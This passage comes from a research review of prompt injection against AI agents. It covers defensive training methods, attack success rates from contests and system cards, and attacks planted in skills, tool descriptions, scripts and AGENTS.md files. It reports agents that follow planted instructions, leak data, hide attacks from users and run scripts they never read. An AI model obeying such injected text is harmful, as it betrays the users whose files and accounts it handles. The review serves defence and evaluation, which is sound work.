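| AgentDojo ASR | 14.7% | 0% | 1.9% |
| WASP utility | 62.2% | 45.9% | 59.5% |
| WASP ASR | 2.4% | 1.2% | 0% |
| ASR for optimised attacks | 98.1% | 53.8% | 47.1% |

SecAlign's 0% attack success rate on AgentDojo came from a model that could hardly complete any tasks. Meta SecAlign's gain in utility probably won't recur with other models. The original model often failed to produce a usable tool call or got stuck in loops, and training happened to remove these faults for reasons the researchers can't explain. On three other models, AgentDojo utility fell by one to two percentage points.

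The AgentDojo tests combined training with a second defence, in which the harness repeated the user's request after tool results. Chen and colleagues report that tests without this repetition support the same conclusion.

### Training on whole agent runs

StruQ and SecAlign train models on single answers, but an agent may encounter injected instructions partway through a task and must then choose its next action. *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains models on complete runs in four stages.

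1. They start with recorded runs in which an expert agent completes a user's task, and insert planted instructions into about 38% of the tool results. The expert's next action remains the right one, because the user's task hasn't changed.
2. They show the agent each run up to a given step and sample three possible next actions. Some of these obey the planted text.
3. A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, compares the sampled actions with the expert's. It writes a short reflection that restates the user's goal, identifies the injection, and explains why the expert's action is better and what the others might lead to.
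4. They fine-tune the agent to produce the reflection and then the expert's action.

The loss for one step is

> L = −log P_θ(C | H) − log P_θ(a | H, C)

where H is the run so far, C the reflection, a the expert's action, and P_θ the probability under the model in training. Unlike the preference loss, this contains no term that directly makes the bad actions less likely. They affect training only through the text of the reflection.

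In one run, the user wanted to save a web article and check that it was in the list of downloaded files. The list contained an injected instruction to create a folder in a sensitive part of the system. One sampled action was to follow the instruction, another was to ask the user whether to follow it, and the third was to tell the user that it was still outstanding. The reflection rejected all three in favour of the expert's report, which said only that the download had worked, though a user might reasonably want to hear about the injected instruction.

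The training set contains 3,698 runs built from 402 user tasks. On AgentDojo, training reduced the attack success rate of Llama-3.1-8B from 7.6% to 1.3% and raised its utility from 27.8% to 37.1%. On the same model, Meta SecAlign had a slightly lower attack success rate (0.9%) but also lower utility (23.7%). On Qwen3-8B, training reduced the attack success rate from 17.0% to 1.1% but also reduced utility from 60.8% to 51.6%.

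The method's main advantage is against attackers that learn. Wang and colleagues trained a separate attacker model against each defended model, rewarding it when an injection worked. The attack success rate rose above 60% against Meta SecAlign but ended below 20% against their own method. Much of the difference seems to come from reflection, the comparison of good and bad actions. When they trained Qwen3-8B without it, the final rate was 65%, compared with 17% for the full method. These adaptive attacks used InjecAgent, a simpler benchmark that mostly tests single steps, so the results are weaker evidence about long jobs.

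The Qwen models also received a hand-written instruction to restate the goal, look for injections and consider which action is best. On Qwen3-8B without the special training, this instruction reduced the attack success rate only from 17.0% to 14.8%, and on banking tasks the rate rose from 31% to 37%. With both the training and the instruction, the attack success rate was 1.1%. Wang and colleagues conclude that the instruction triggers the trained behaviour and is not a defence by itself.

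### What developers disclose about automated attackers

OpenAI trains its products against an attacker model that also learns. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes training on ordinary agent tasks, such as browsing or handling email, in which the attacker edits one piece of outside content. The attacker can test drafts on the defending model before submitting one. It earns a reward if the attack works and obeys the rules, which forbid, for example, rewriting parts of the system that a real attacker couldn't touch. The defending model earns its reward for resisting the attack and finishing the user's task, so it can't earn that reward by refusing to work.

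In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow set of attacks. Training the attacker against several models with different weaknesses produced more varied attacks. OpenAI has used attacks from earlier versions of GPT-Red in training since GPT-5.2, and attacks from GPT-Red itself in training GPT-5.6.

OpenAI kept agentic coding tasks, the kind Codex does, out of this part of GPT-5.6's training so that it could test on them. Any resistance gained on those tasks therefore had to carry over from other tasks. The attacker also couldn't alter privileged files such as a Codex user's AGENTS.md, so this training included no poisoned versions of them.

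OpenAI describes the computing power used for GPT-Red only as roughly equal to that of the reinforcement learning for its recent GPT-5 models. Its account of ChatGPT's defences doesn't describe the training data or method.

Wallace and colleagues cite Anthropic's work as an example of a common approach, which is to reward a model for resisting attacks collected from human testers, other language models or real attackers. They argue that these collections are too small, so models learn the particular attacks in them and remain vulnerable to new ones. Chen and colleagues describe the intended defence in Google's Gemini and OpenAI's models as giving tool results lower priority, which is the idea behind the instruction hierarchy. They warn that the commercial services they tested from both companies may include hidden filters and other protections. An outsider who measures a low attack success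 rate therefore can't tell how much of it is due to training.

### Why training gives no guarantee

All these methods change the probabilities of the model's responses. The preference loss can make the model a thousand times less likely to open the tax return on one inbox, but it can't make the probability zero. Whether the model resists an injection in a different inbox depends on what it learned from the training examples. SecAlign's examples fitted the rule "ignore the last instruction" just as well as the intended rule, and researchers noticed this only when they tested larger models on agent tasks.

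An adaptive attacker searches for inputs where the learned behaviour fails. Chen and colleagues found that 68% of the injections a language model had refined against StruQ were closely related in meaning to the user's instruction. StruQ's training had used unrelated instructions, so the model had not been trained on attacks like these. The attacks also resemble the social engineering that OpenAI considers most effective in practice.

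Chen and colleagues concede in *Meta-SecAlign* that their model, like existing defences, remains vulnerable to strong adaptive attacks, whether the attacker uses the model's weights, automated search or reinforcement learning. They write that prompt injection "is not solved", but object that attacks using the weights assume an unrealistically strong attacker. This is fair for closed products, but anyone can download an open model's weights. The objection also doesn't cover the attacker that Wang and colleagues trained, which learned from the target's responses.

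*SecAlign* had already stated that its method was not a standalone solution. A follow-up, *SecPO* (2026), makes the training adaptive. At each step, one language model generates several injections, another judges which works best on the current version of the model being trained, and training uses that one. This takes 18 hours on 16 high-end processors for Llama-3.1-8B, while Meta SecAlign takes under half an hour on eight for a model of the same size. Even with harder attacks, training covers only a sample of what an attacker could write.

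### Instructions in files that users want followed

StruQ and Meta SecAlign both depend on the harness to label trusted and untrusted text correctly. In the OpenClaw group chats, the harness mislabelled strangers' messages by giving them the user's role. Training can make such a mistake worse, because the model has learned to give more weight to text with a privileged label (*When Context Gets Root*, 2026).

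Correct labels also aren't enough in every case. A user who asks the agent to read the landlord's notice and adjust the rent wants it to act on the notice's contents. The agent should use the new amount, but it shouldn't follow an instruction to send the money to a new account unless the user would accept that change. Both the amount and the instruction arrive as tool results and concern the rent. A to-do list is even harder to handle because it consists entirely of instructions.

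In the training pairs for StruQ and Meta SecAlign, the right answer always ignores the instruction in the data. Chen and colleagues tested whether Meta SecAlign could reword commands without carrying them out. It succeeded 78.9% of the time, compared with 19.8% for the original model. This shows that it can treat a command as text, but not that it can tell which commands in a file the user wants carried out.

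Defensive skills depend on the same distinction. OpenClaw's model opens a skill by reading a file, so the user's rules can reach it through the same channel as a stranger's document. A model trained to ignore every instruction in a file would ignore those rules too. If the model makes an exception for skills, an attacker who can write or alter a skill benefits from that exception.

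## How often do trained models still obey injected instructions?

Published attack success rates for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 include 0.5%, 4.7%, 8.0% and 63%. All four may be accurate, because the tests differ in who attacks, how many tries the attacker gets and what counts as success.

### The contest behind OpenClaw's advice

The 0.5% comes from the public contest that OpenClaw cites when it advises users to choose a strong model. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, ran the contest over three weeks with $40,000 in prizes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and that 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded.

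Each of the 41 scenarios gives the agent an ordinary task and the attacker one place to write, such as a product review, a code comment or an advert beside a booking form. In 18 scenarios the agent calls tools such as email, in 15 it does programming work, and in eight it operates a screen with mouse and keyboard. The harmful action is always closely related to the task. In one scenario, the user asks for urgent emails, and the attacker must get the agent to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

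Participants could read the conversation up to the point of attack and knew which action they had to cause, but not which model they were attacking. They could test a text, see the response and revise the text before submitting it for judging. A program then checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model scored whether the agent's reply hid the attack from the user. Success required both in 32 scenarios, only the check on the action in seven, and only the check on the reply in two, although OpenClaw describes it as always requiring both.

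The strict criterion greatly affects the rates. Dziemian and colleagues also report how often a harmful action came with a reply that passed the second check, so we can roughly estimate how often the agent took the harmful action, whether or not its reply passed.

| Model | Attack success rate | Share of harmful actions with a reply that passed | Harmful actions per attempt, hidden or not |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
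| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | 24% | about 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0% | 37% | about 3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.3% | 42% | about 3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% | 53% | about 16% |

The last column matters more to a user whose tax return has gone to a stranger, since reading about it in the summary doesn't undo the leak. The gaps between models are also smaller in that column. Attacks succeeded 17 times as often against Gemini 2.5 Pro as against Opus 4.5, but Gemini took the harmful action only about eight times as often. The column's estimates are probably still too low, because attempts that nobody submitted for judging counted as failures, and participants had little reason to submit one in which the agent did the harm and then told the user.

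Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound, because real attackers seldom see the user's conversation or know which tools the agent has. They also switched off the developers' filters and, for most models, extended thinking (reasoning that the model writes out before it acts). But the rates count every failed draft that came before a working attack. When the researchers reran successful attacks on the same model, those against Claude and GPT models worked again at least half the time. An attacker who already has a working text therefore has a much better than 0.5% chance of success.

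Injected text that works on one model may also work on others. The researchers reran 2,679 successful attacks on every model in the contest. Opus 4.5 obeyed 2.5% of them, and Alibaba's Qwen3 VL 235B obeyed 53%. The 44 attacks that had originally beaten Opus 4.5 worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time, while none of those collected against Qwen worked on Opus 4.5. One template, with small changes, succeeded in 21 scenarios and on nine models. This helps an attacker who plants text on a public page without knowing which agent will read it.

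The contest also included Meta's SecAlign-70B, the model from the previous section that resisted nearly all attacks on AgentDojo. Dziemian and colleagues group it with the open models, which were generally less robust. They kept at most nine successful attacks per scenario for each model and had 217 against SecAlign, so participants beat it in at least 25 scenarios. Participants beat Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios used for the final results, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

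### Results by setting, with and without added safeguards

Developers release each major model with a system card, a document that describes the tests they ran beforehand. Anthropic's cards report coding, browsing and computer use separately, and often compare the model alone with the model plus the protections Anthropic adds in its products.

The figures below for Opus 4.5 come from Anthropic. VentureBeat took those for Opus 4.6 in coding and over 200 attempts from that model's card, and the Opus 4.8 figures come from a separate VentureBeat article. Most of the others come from *Prompt Injection Robustness*, hugobowne's notes on the Claude Mythos Preview card.

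| Setting | Model | What the rate counts | Model alone | With added safeguards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coding | Opus 4.6 | up to 200 attempts | 0% | – |
| Coding | Opus 4.8 | one attempt | 7.0% | 2.1% |
| Browsing | Opus 4.5 | each attack by an adaptive attacker | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| Browsing | Sonnet 4.6 | share of 148 cases | 55.4% | 4.1% |
| Browsing | Opus 4.6 | share of 148 cases | 80.4% | 7.4% |
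| Browsing | Mythos Preview | share of 148 cases | 0.7% | 0% |
| Browsing | Opus 4.8 | headline rate | about 31% | – |
| Computer use | Sonnet 4.6 | one attempt | 12.0% | – |
| Computer use | Opus 4.6 | one attempt | 17.8% | – |
| Computer use | Opus 4.6 | up to 200 attempts | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Computer use | Mythos Preview | one attempt | 0.4% | – |

A model that resists injected instructions in one setting may not resist them in another. Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in a constrained coding environment, but an attacker with 200 attempts at its computer use usually succeeded. Coding also had the lowest overall rate of successful attacks in the contest (2.5%, against 3.1% for computer use and 4.8% for other tools). Dziemian and colleagues suggest that their coding scenarios, built from real transcripts, look more like the material developers use in safety training.

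Where the model alone did badly, the safeguards cut the browsing rates by a factor of five to fourteen. They helped much less against repeated attacks in computer use. Anthropic developed its improved browsing safeguards after the first preview of its browser extension. Someone who runs the same model in OpenClaw may not get these safeguards, so the "model alone" column is the more cautious guide.

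Anthropic's later models do far better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that Claude Opus 5 failed in none of 129 browsing scenarios. That result is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3% at the 95% confidence level, assuming the scenarios resemble the attacks a user would meet. Anthropic says that Opus 5's biggest agent safety improvement over Opus 4.8 was in handling prompt injection in coding, computer use and browsing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its successor, Claude Opus 5.5, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt injection test it includes. It also warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions.

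OpenAI reports its main results without this split. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the share of indirect attacks that the model resists rises from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.79% for Astra, so the attack success rate falls from 3.77% to 0.21%. The attacks come from GPT-Red, so the test favours a model trained against similar attacks.

In another OpenAI test, which is closer to the browsing case, an agent with a browsing task can reach a simulated message board full of instructions to do things like disclose private information. GPT-5.6 Sol followed them in 52% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI had repeatedly revised this test to provoke bad behaviour, so the 52% isn't an estimate of how often Sol would follow such instructions in ordinary use.

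### Gray Swan's attacks in three sets of results

Anthropic and OpenAI also publish results on collections of attacks that succeeded in Gray Swan's contests. The score is the chance that at least one of up to 15 attempts works, averaged over the scenarios. Schneier (2026) quotes Anthropic's results in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*. According to TechFeed, the collection behind those results contains 1,130 attacks across 28 scenarios. OpenAI used 1,810 attacks.

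Gray Swan now also publishes results itself in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which covers 17 benchmarks. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives the tracker's prompt injection results for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and some other models.

| Model | Anthropic's card | OpenAI's card | Gray Swan's tracker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | – | – |
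| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 8.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 27.0% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% | – | – |
| Meta's Muse Spark | 16.5% | – | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon | – | – | 2.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | – | – | 2.5% |
| Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | – | – | 94.3% |

GPT-5.6 Sol is the only model here with two results, and they differ by seven percentage points even though both tests allow 15 attempts and draw on the same company's contests. The tests use different attack collections and may also differ in safeguards, since OpenAI tested a version of Astra with safeguards enabled. It is therefore reasonable to compare scores within one column, but not to compare Astra's 8.5% with Opus 5's 2.0%, although Sol's results suggest that Astra faced the harder collection.

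### What repeated attempts add

The general form of the earlier calculation, for k independent attempts that each succeed with probability p, puts the chance of at least one success at

> P = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each injection attempt independently has an 8% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or about 57%. That chance passes 50% on the ninth attempt and approaches 100% as the attempts continue.

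In one set of unverified figures, the attack success rate against Claude Sonnet 4.6 in computer use is about 8% per attempt and 50% with unlimited attempts, while the rate in coding is 0%. hugobowne gives higher single-attempt rates for the same model, 12.0% with extended thinking and 14.4% without. If the 8% and 50% figures are right, the attempts are not independent, because the success rate for independent attempts would keep rising towards 100%.

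These numbers would result if the agent always resisted in half the scenarios and failed on 16% of attempts in the other half. The average success rate of the attack would be 8% after one attempt and about 41% after ten. It could never exceed 50%, because the attack never succeeds in the resistant half. In general, when the probability varies between scenarios, applying the formula to the average overstates the chance that repeated attempts succeed, since many of the extra attempts go to scenarios where the attack hardly ever works.

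Better-documented results follow this pattern. The Opus 4.5 figures below come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, which reports on a Gray Swan test that used very strong attacks.

| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Independence predicts | Measured |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
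| Claude Opus 4.6, computer use | 17.8% | 200 | nearly 100% | 78.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |

The formula overstates the risk in every row, most clearly over many attempts. The contest reruns also show that attempts are not independent. If each attempt succeeded independently at the average rate, an attack that had worked once on Opus 4.5 would have worked again only about 0.5% of the time, but it worked at least half the time.

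Attackers who learn from their failures raise the success rate. In the contest, successes against each model grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, so participants as a group hadn't run out of attacks when it ended.

The relevant success rate depends on the attacker. For someone who sends one email to ten thousand strangers, it is the rate for a single attempt. Someone who wants one particular person's files can keep writing, so the rate after many attempts is closer to the risk that person faces. Unlike the contest's participants, however, an outsider who emails an agent usually can't see how the agent responds, and so learns less from each attempt.

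### Why the rates don't form a ranking

Anthropic's browsing figures for Opus 4.5 (8.0%) and Opus 4.6 (80.4%) are not directly comparable, because the first is a share of individual attacks and the second a share of 148 cases. The rise in the coding rate from 0% for Opus 4.6 to 7.0% for Opus 4.8 is also hard to interpret, because it could reflect a weaker model, a stronger attacker or a less constrained environment.

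The four rates for Opus 4.5 differ because they measure different things. The 0.5% rate is an average over all attempts in the contest, where success usually required concealment. The 4.7% rate is for one attempt at a very strong attack, and the 63% rate is for a hundred such attempts. The 8.0% rate is for an automated attacker that adapts to the model in a browser. The harness also affects the rate. In LivePI, where totals for five models ranged from 10.7% to 29.6%, a default setting in OpenClaw accounted for most of Opus 4.6's failures.

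Fixed collections of attacks also become outdated. After the contest, Gray Swan gave each participating developer the successful attacks on its own models to help it improve their robustness. This benefits users, but a later test that reuses those attacks may show only how well developers have dealt with them. TechFeed reports that Anthropic adopted the newer collection because Claude models had nearly reached the top score on the previous one. Gray Swan keeps the items in its tracker private, and Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports $300,000 in prizes for new attacks.

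A low score on one collection of attacks also may not carry over to another. PromptArmor claims in *FrontierBreach* that its attacks on long office tasks succeed against leading models from every provider, including Gemini 4 Carbon, which Gray Swan's attackers beat only 2.5% of the time. PromptArmor ran this test itself and sells AI security services, so it has an interest in showing that the models are vulnerable.

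Few of the results are fully independent. Anthropic and OpenAI designed and ran their own tests, including the browsing and GPT-Red tests, and chose what to publish. Gray Swan supplied the attacks for the shared collections, but the developers reported the results in their own cards. Developers also sponsored the contest, which Anthropic proposed, and the paper's authors include staff from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and two government institutes. The contest hid the models' names from participants, which made favouritism harder.

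The tracker is the most independent of these sources. Gray Swan says it pays for the public evaluations itself and controls the findings. It still works with the companies it evaluates, and it developed 12 new benchmarks with Nvidia, whose model nevertheless received the worst prompt injection score.

### Are stronger models safer?

OpenClaw advises users to pick the latest and best model available for any agent with tools. It cites the contest, where robustness rose with capability within a model family. Among the Claude 4.5 models, Opus, the largest, had the lowest attack success rate, followed by Sonnet and then Haiku, the smallest. On Anthropic's version of the Gray Swan test, GPT-5.6 Sol also did better than the less capable Terra and Luna, and Opus 5 did better than Sonnet 5.

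In other tests, smaller models resisted better. In Anthropic's browser test without safeguards, attacks succeeded 12.0% of the time against Haiku 4.5 and 13.8% against Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet 4.6 resisted better than the larger Opus 4.6 in both browsing and computer use. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives attack success rates on OpenAI's indirect test of 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna, the opposite of their order on the Gray Swan test. For the next generation, the figure in Cross's *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026) puts GPT-6 Sol well behind the more capable Astra. If the figure is right, the larger model is again more robust.

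Newer models aren't always more robust. Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had the same rate of 13.8% in the browser test, and GPT-5.6 Sol barely improved on GPT-5.5 in the Gray Swan test (20.0% against 20.8%). The blogger cozypet reads Anthropic's card for Opus 4.8 as showing that the model, without safeguards, resists injections less well than Opus 4.7.

Across model families, general capability is only weakly linked to how often injected instructions succeed. Dziemian and colleagues compared each model's attack success rate with its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The correlation was −0.31, so the science scores account for only about a tenth of the variation in attack success rates. With so few models, a correlation at least that strong would appear about 30% of the time even if there were no real link (p = 0.3). Gemini 2.5 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2 both scored around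 85% on the science questions, but their attack success rates were 8.5% and 4.8%. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its general capability. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reported similar findings from an earlier contest with 44 scenarios.

Extended thinking has had a modest effect on attack success in tests. In computer use, it lowered the single-attempt attack success rate for Opus 4.6 from 20.0% to 17.8%. In the contest's reruns, attacks on Kimi K2 succeeded 30% of the time with thinking and 35% without. For Mythos Preview, the rate was about 0.4% with or without thinking.

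Some changes between generations are too large and sudden to be explained by a gradual rise in capability. The single-attempt attack success rate in computer use fell from 17.8% for Opus 4.6 to 0.4% for Mythos Preview. OpenAI attributes Astra's robustness to continued training with GPT-Red. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came last in the contest, but Gemini 4 Argon has the best prompt injection score in Gray Swan's tracker. A user who wants a robust model would therefore do better to check recent tests of that exact model than rely on its size or maker.

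This matters most for people who run an open model on their own hardware. The tracker found that open models are generally more vulnerable, and Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, points out that people who host a model themselves need it to behave well by default. They have no developer's service adding safeguards, so any protection beyond the model's training has to come from the harness or from rules they write.

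## Why do injections in skills and instruction files succeed more often?

Most of the attacks counted in the rates above arrived in web pages, emails, screenshots or command output, which developers train their models to distrust. But users want the agent to follow skills and instruction files, so an attacker who gets text into one can succeed even against models that reject nearly all ordinary injections.

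### Five models and six sets of attacks

*ClawGuard* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from LivePI's, tested five models in OpenClaw against six published collections of attacks. Three collections put the instructions in outside content, such as web pages, documents and search results. Two put them in tools accessed through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside services. Each MCP tool comes with a description that tells the model what the tool does, and a malicious provider can plant instructions there. The sixth collection, Skill-Inject, puts them in skills. The table shows attack success rates without any added defence.

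| Collection | Where the attack is | Cases | DeepSeek-V3.2 | MiniMax-M2.5 | Qwen3.5-397B | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AgentDojo | outside content | 194 | 3.1% | 2.6% | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| InjecAgent | outside content | 544 | 2.0% | 2.6% | 1.7% | 0% | 0% |
| ChatInject | outside content | 194 | 6.2% | 3.1% | 6.2% | 0% | 0% |
| MCPTox | tools | 438 | 66.4% | 39.5% | 38.1% | 35.6% | 9.6% |
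| MCPSecurityBench | tools | 280 | 68.9% | 17.1% | 30.4% | 0.7% | 0% |
| Skill-Inject | skills | 84 | 60.7% | 39.3% | 40.5% | 29.8% | 1.2% |

The contrast is clearest in GPT-5.4, which obeyed none of the 932 injections in outside content but 25 of the 84 in skills. Claude Sonnet 4.6 obeyed only one of those 84, so a model can resist this particular set almost completely.

The test collections differ in age as well as in where the attack is placed. AgentDojo and InjecAgent date from 2024, so developers have had time to train against attacks like theirs. *AutoRedClaw* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 obeyed at most 1% of AgentDojo's injections. On 30 newly written injections in emails, files and web pages, the rate was 23.3% for Codex with GPT-5.4 and 16.7% for Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5. The age of the tests therefore probably explains some of the gap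 in the table.

### Why spotting an instruction no longer helps

A model trained with StruQ or Meta SecAlign only has to detect instructions that appear where they don't belong. Nearly every line of a skill is an instruction that belongs there, so the model has to determine whether the user would authorise a particular step.

A skill for handling invoices might tell the agent to copy each finished invoice to an archive. This is good practice if the user owns the archive but theft if an attacker does, and the skill's text may not show who owns it. The restructuring email posed a similar problem, but the agent had more reason to distrust it because it came from a stranger, whereas the user chose to install the skill.

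Zhao, Li and colleagues also tested two earlier defences that look for actions the user didn't ask for. MELON hides the user's task and checks whether the agent would still make the same tool call, which would mean that outside text had caused it. Task Shield checks whether each action contributes to the user's task. The attack success rate on Skill-Inject, averaged over the five models, was 34.3% without a defence, 30.5% with MELON and 24.8% with Task Shield. Zhao, Li and colleagues explain that an attacker who adds harmful content to a skill or tool can make the harmful action look relevant to the task. They had to rebuild both defences for OpenClaw, so the original versions might do better.

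The same problem arises whenever the user wants the agent to follow a document. Help Net Security's *Hidden instructions in README files can make AI agents leak data* (2026) describes a test with 500 README files, which explain how to set up software. Researchers added a harmful step to the set-up instructions, and agents sent out private data in up to 85% of cases. Fifteen human reviewers read three files each, and none identified the malicious instruction.

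### ClawGuard's rules for each task

ClawGuard is a defence that checks the agent's actions while the agent works. It combines rules enforced by code with judgements by a language model.

1. Before the agent reads any outside content, the model drafts rules from the user's request alone. These list the folders, web domains and commands the task needs, and the user can correct them. For a request to summarise some blog posts and save the result, the rules would allow that website and the reports folder, and forbid shell commands.
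2. A set of fixed rules applies to every task, and the drafted rules can't override them. They forbid access to stored credentials and changes to the agent's own configuration, among other things.
3. Before a skill's first use, a language model reads it and accepts or rejects it. The verdict stands until the skill changes.
4. At each tool call, code removes recognisable secrets such as login keys, then compares the command, file path and destination with the rules. Any forbidden item blocks the call. If the rules allow every item, the call goes ahead. Otherwise it waits for the user's approval.

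With ClawGuard running, the mean attack success rate fell from 34.3% to 8.3% on Skill-Inject, from 37.9% to 10.5% on MCPTox, and from 23.4% to 5.4% on MCPSecurityBench. For GPT-5.4 on Skill-Inject, the rate fell from 29.8% to 6.0%.

The researchers denied every approval request in these security tests. Under the same policy, OpenClaw kept 87.4% of its original utility on a separate set of web, operating-system and programming tasks. It kept the least on web tasks (78.5%) and the most on programming tasks (94.9%). When the user could approve up to three requests per task, it kept 95.1% overall. No security test covered that setting, so the 8.3% can't be assumed to hold there, because a user who approves requests to get the work done may also approve the attacker's.

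Some of the attacks that still succeeded changed the content of the work and needed no forbidden action. In one, a document-editing skill contained a supposed company policy to delete paragraphs that mention topics such as climate or diversity. The agent edits the file the user asked it to edit, with a tool it is allowed to use, so a rule about commands, paths and destinations does not block the deletion.

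ClawGuard also depends on the model it protects, because that model drafts the rules for each task. Zhao, Li and colleagues tested ClawGuard on 283 skills from a public registry that existing scanners had labelled malicious or suspicious. With the weakest model, the share of data-theft attacks that failed rose from 41% to 67%, so a third still succeeded.

### Attacks fitted to the skill

*SkillHarm* (Ning, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest success rates for poisoned skills. A coding agent built 879 attacks into 71 skills, fitting each attack to the skill's normal procedure. The assumed attacker publishes the skill and knows its purpose, but not what any particular user will ask. After each run, a program checks whether the intended harm has happened, such as weakened access controls on a protected file.

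In 687 cases, the harm occurs during the first task that uses the skill. In the other 192, the first task only alters the skill's own files, and the harm occurs when a later task uses the skill again. The table gives the attack success rate for all runs and for only those in which the agent opened or ran the poisoned file.

| Harness and model | Immediate harm, all runs | Immediate harm, file opened | Delayed harm, all runs | Delayed harm, file opened |
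| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 86.3% | 90.7% | 69.3% | 77.4% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 81.4% | 85.6% | 65.6% | 72.7% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3 Flash | 63.8% | 81.7% | 45.8% | 61.4% |
| OpenCode, Qwen-3.6 27B | 53.9% | 68.4% | 51.6% | 65.0% |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 52.4% | 62.6% | 51.6% | 70.2% |
| OpenCode, GLM-5.2 | 52.0% | 62.9% | 42.4% | 58.8% |
| OpenCode, Kimi K2.6 | 48.8% | 62.0% | 32.8% | 58.0% |
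| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 27.4% | 41.3% | 9.4% | 41.5% |

If an attack can succeed only when the agent opens the file, the two kinds of rate are related by

> ASR over all runs = share of runs in which the agent opens the file × ASR in those runs

For Opus 4.7 and delayed harm, the share is 9.4 ÷ 41.5, or about 23%. Its 9.4% attack success rate is low more because it didn't open the files than because it resisted the injections. If a later version reads its skills more thoroughly, the rate could rise even if the model is just as good at resisting injections.

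Explicit refusals were rare for most agents. Opus 4.7 noticed the harmful content and refused to act on it in 37.8% of the immediate attacks and Sonnet 4.6 in 25.3%, but the two models in Codex did so in less than 5%. The user often has no sign that anything is wrong, because across six of the agents, the user's own task also succeeded in 48.1% of the runs in which an immediate attack succeeded.

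Sonnet 4.6 obeyed 1.2% of the attacks in Skill-Inject and 52.4% of those in Ning and colleagues' study. The two studies used different harnesses, and Ning and colleagues' attacks fit more closely into each skill's procedure. They also tried each attack on Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, then discarded the 30% that a reviewing model judged faulty, often because the cover story was weak. This selection probably raises the rates for those two models, but it can't fully explain the high rates in the study, since GPT-5.5 wasn't used in the trials and still obeyed 81.4% of the attacks.

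The harness affects the results here too. When Ning and colleagues moved Opus 4.7 from Claude Code to OpenCode, another programming agent, the rate for delayed harm rose from 9.4% to 39.5%. For GPT-5.4, moving from Codex to OpenCode lowered the rate for immediate harm from 86.3% to 76.1%.

### Scripts the agent runs without reading

A skill can include scripts as well as written instructions, and the Claude models were far more vulnerable to attacks through the scripts. Immediate attacks through a skill's scripts succeeded 69.6% of the time against Opus 4.7, compared with 20.8% for attacks through its documents. For Sonnet 4.6, the rates were 88.0% and 46.9%.

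Ning and colleagues found that agents often run a skill's helper scripts without reading them. A model trained to recognise malicious instructions can do so only if the text enters its context. When the agent runs a script, the harness adds only the output to the context, and that output may look normal. The results of document attacks on Opus 4.7 fit this explanation. 19.2% of attacks succeeded when the document spelled out the harmful step, compared with 46.4% when it told the agent to run a script containing that step.

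In Codex, the order was reversed. With GPT-5.4, injections in scripts succeeded 70.7% of the time and injections in documents 88.7%. An attacker has little reason to hide an injection in a script when the agent follows harmful instructions in documents this often.

### Injections that return in later sessions

An injection can outlast its session by poisoning the agent's memory or by getting the agent to write to AGENTS.md. In later sessions, the agent reads the attacker's text in AGENTS.md as part of the user's standing guidance, even though the text came from a stranger's email or web page.

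Other software can write these files too. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a malicious code library that creates an AGENTS.md file during setup of the user's project. Codex trusts such files by design. NVIDIA acknowledges that such an attacker can already run code on the machine, but the file also lets them influence what the agent does next.

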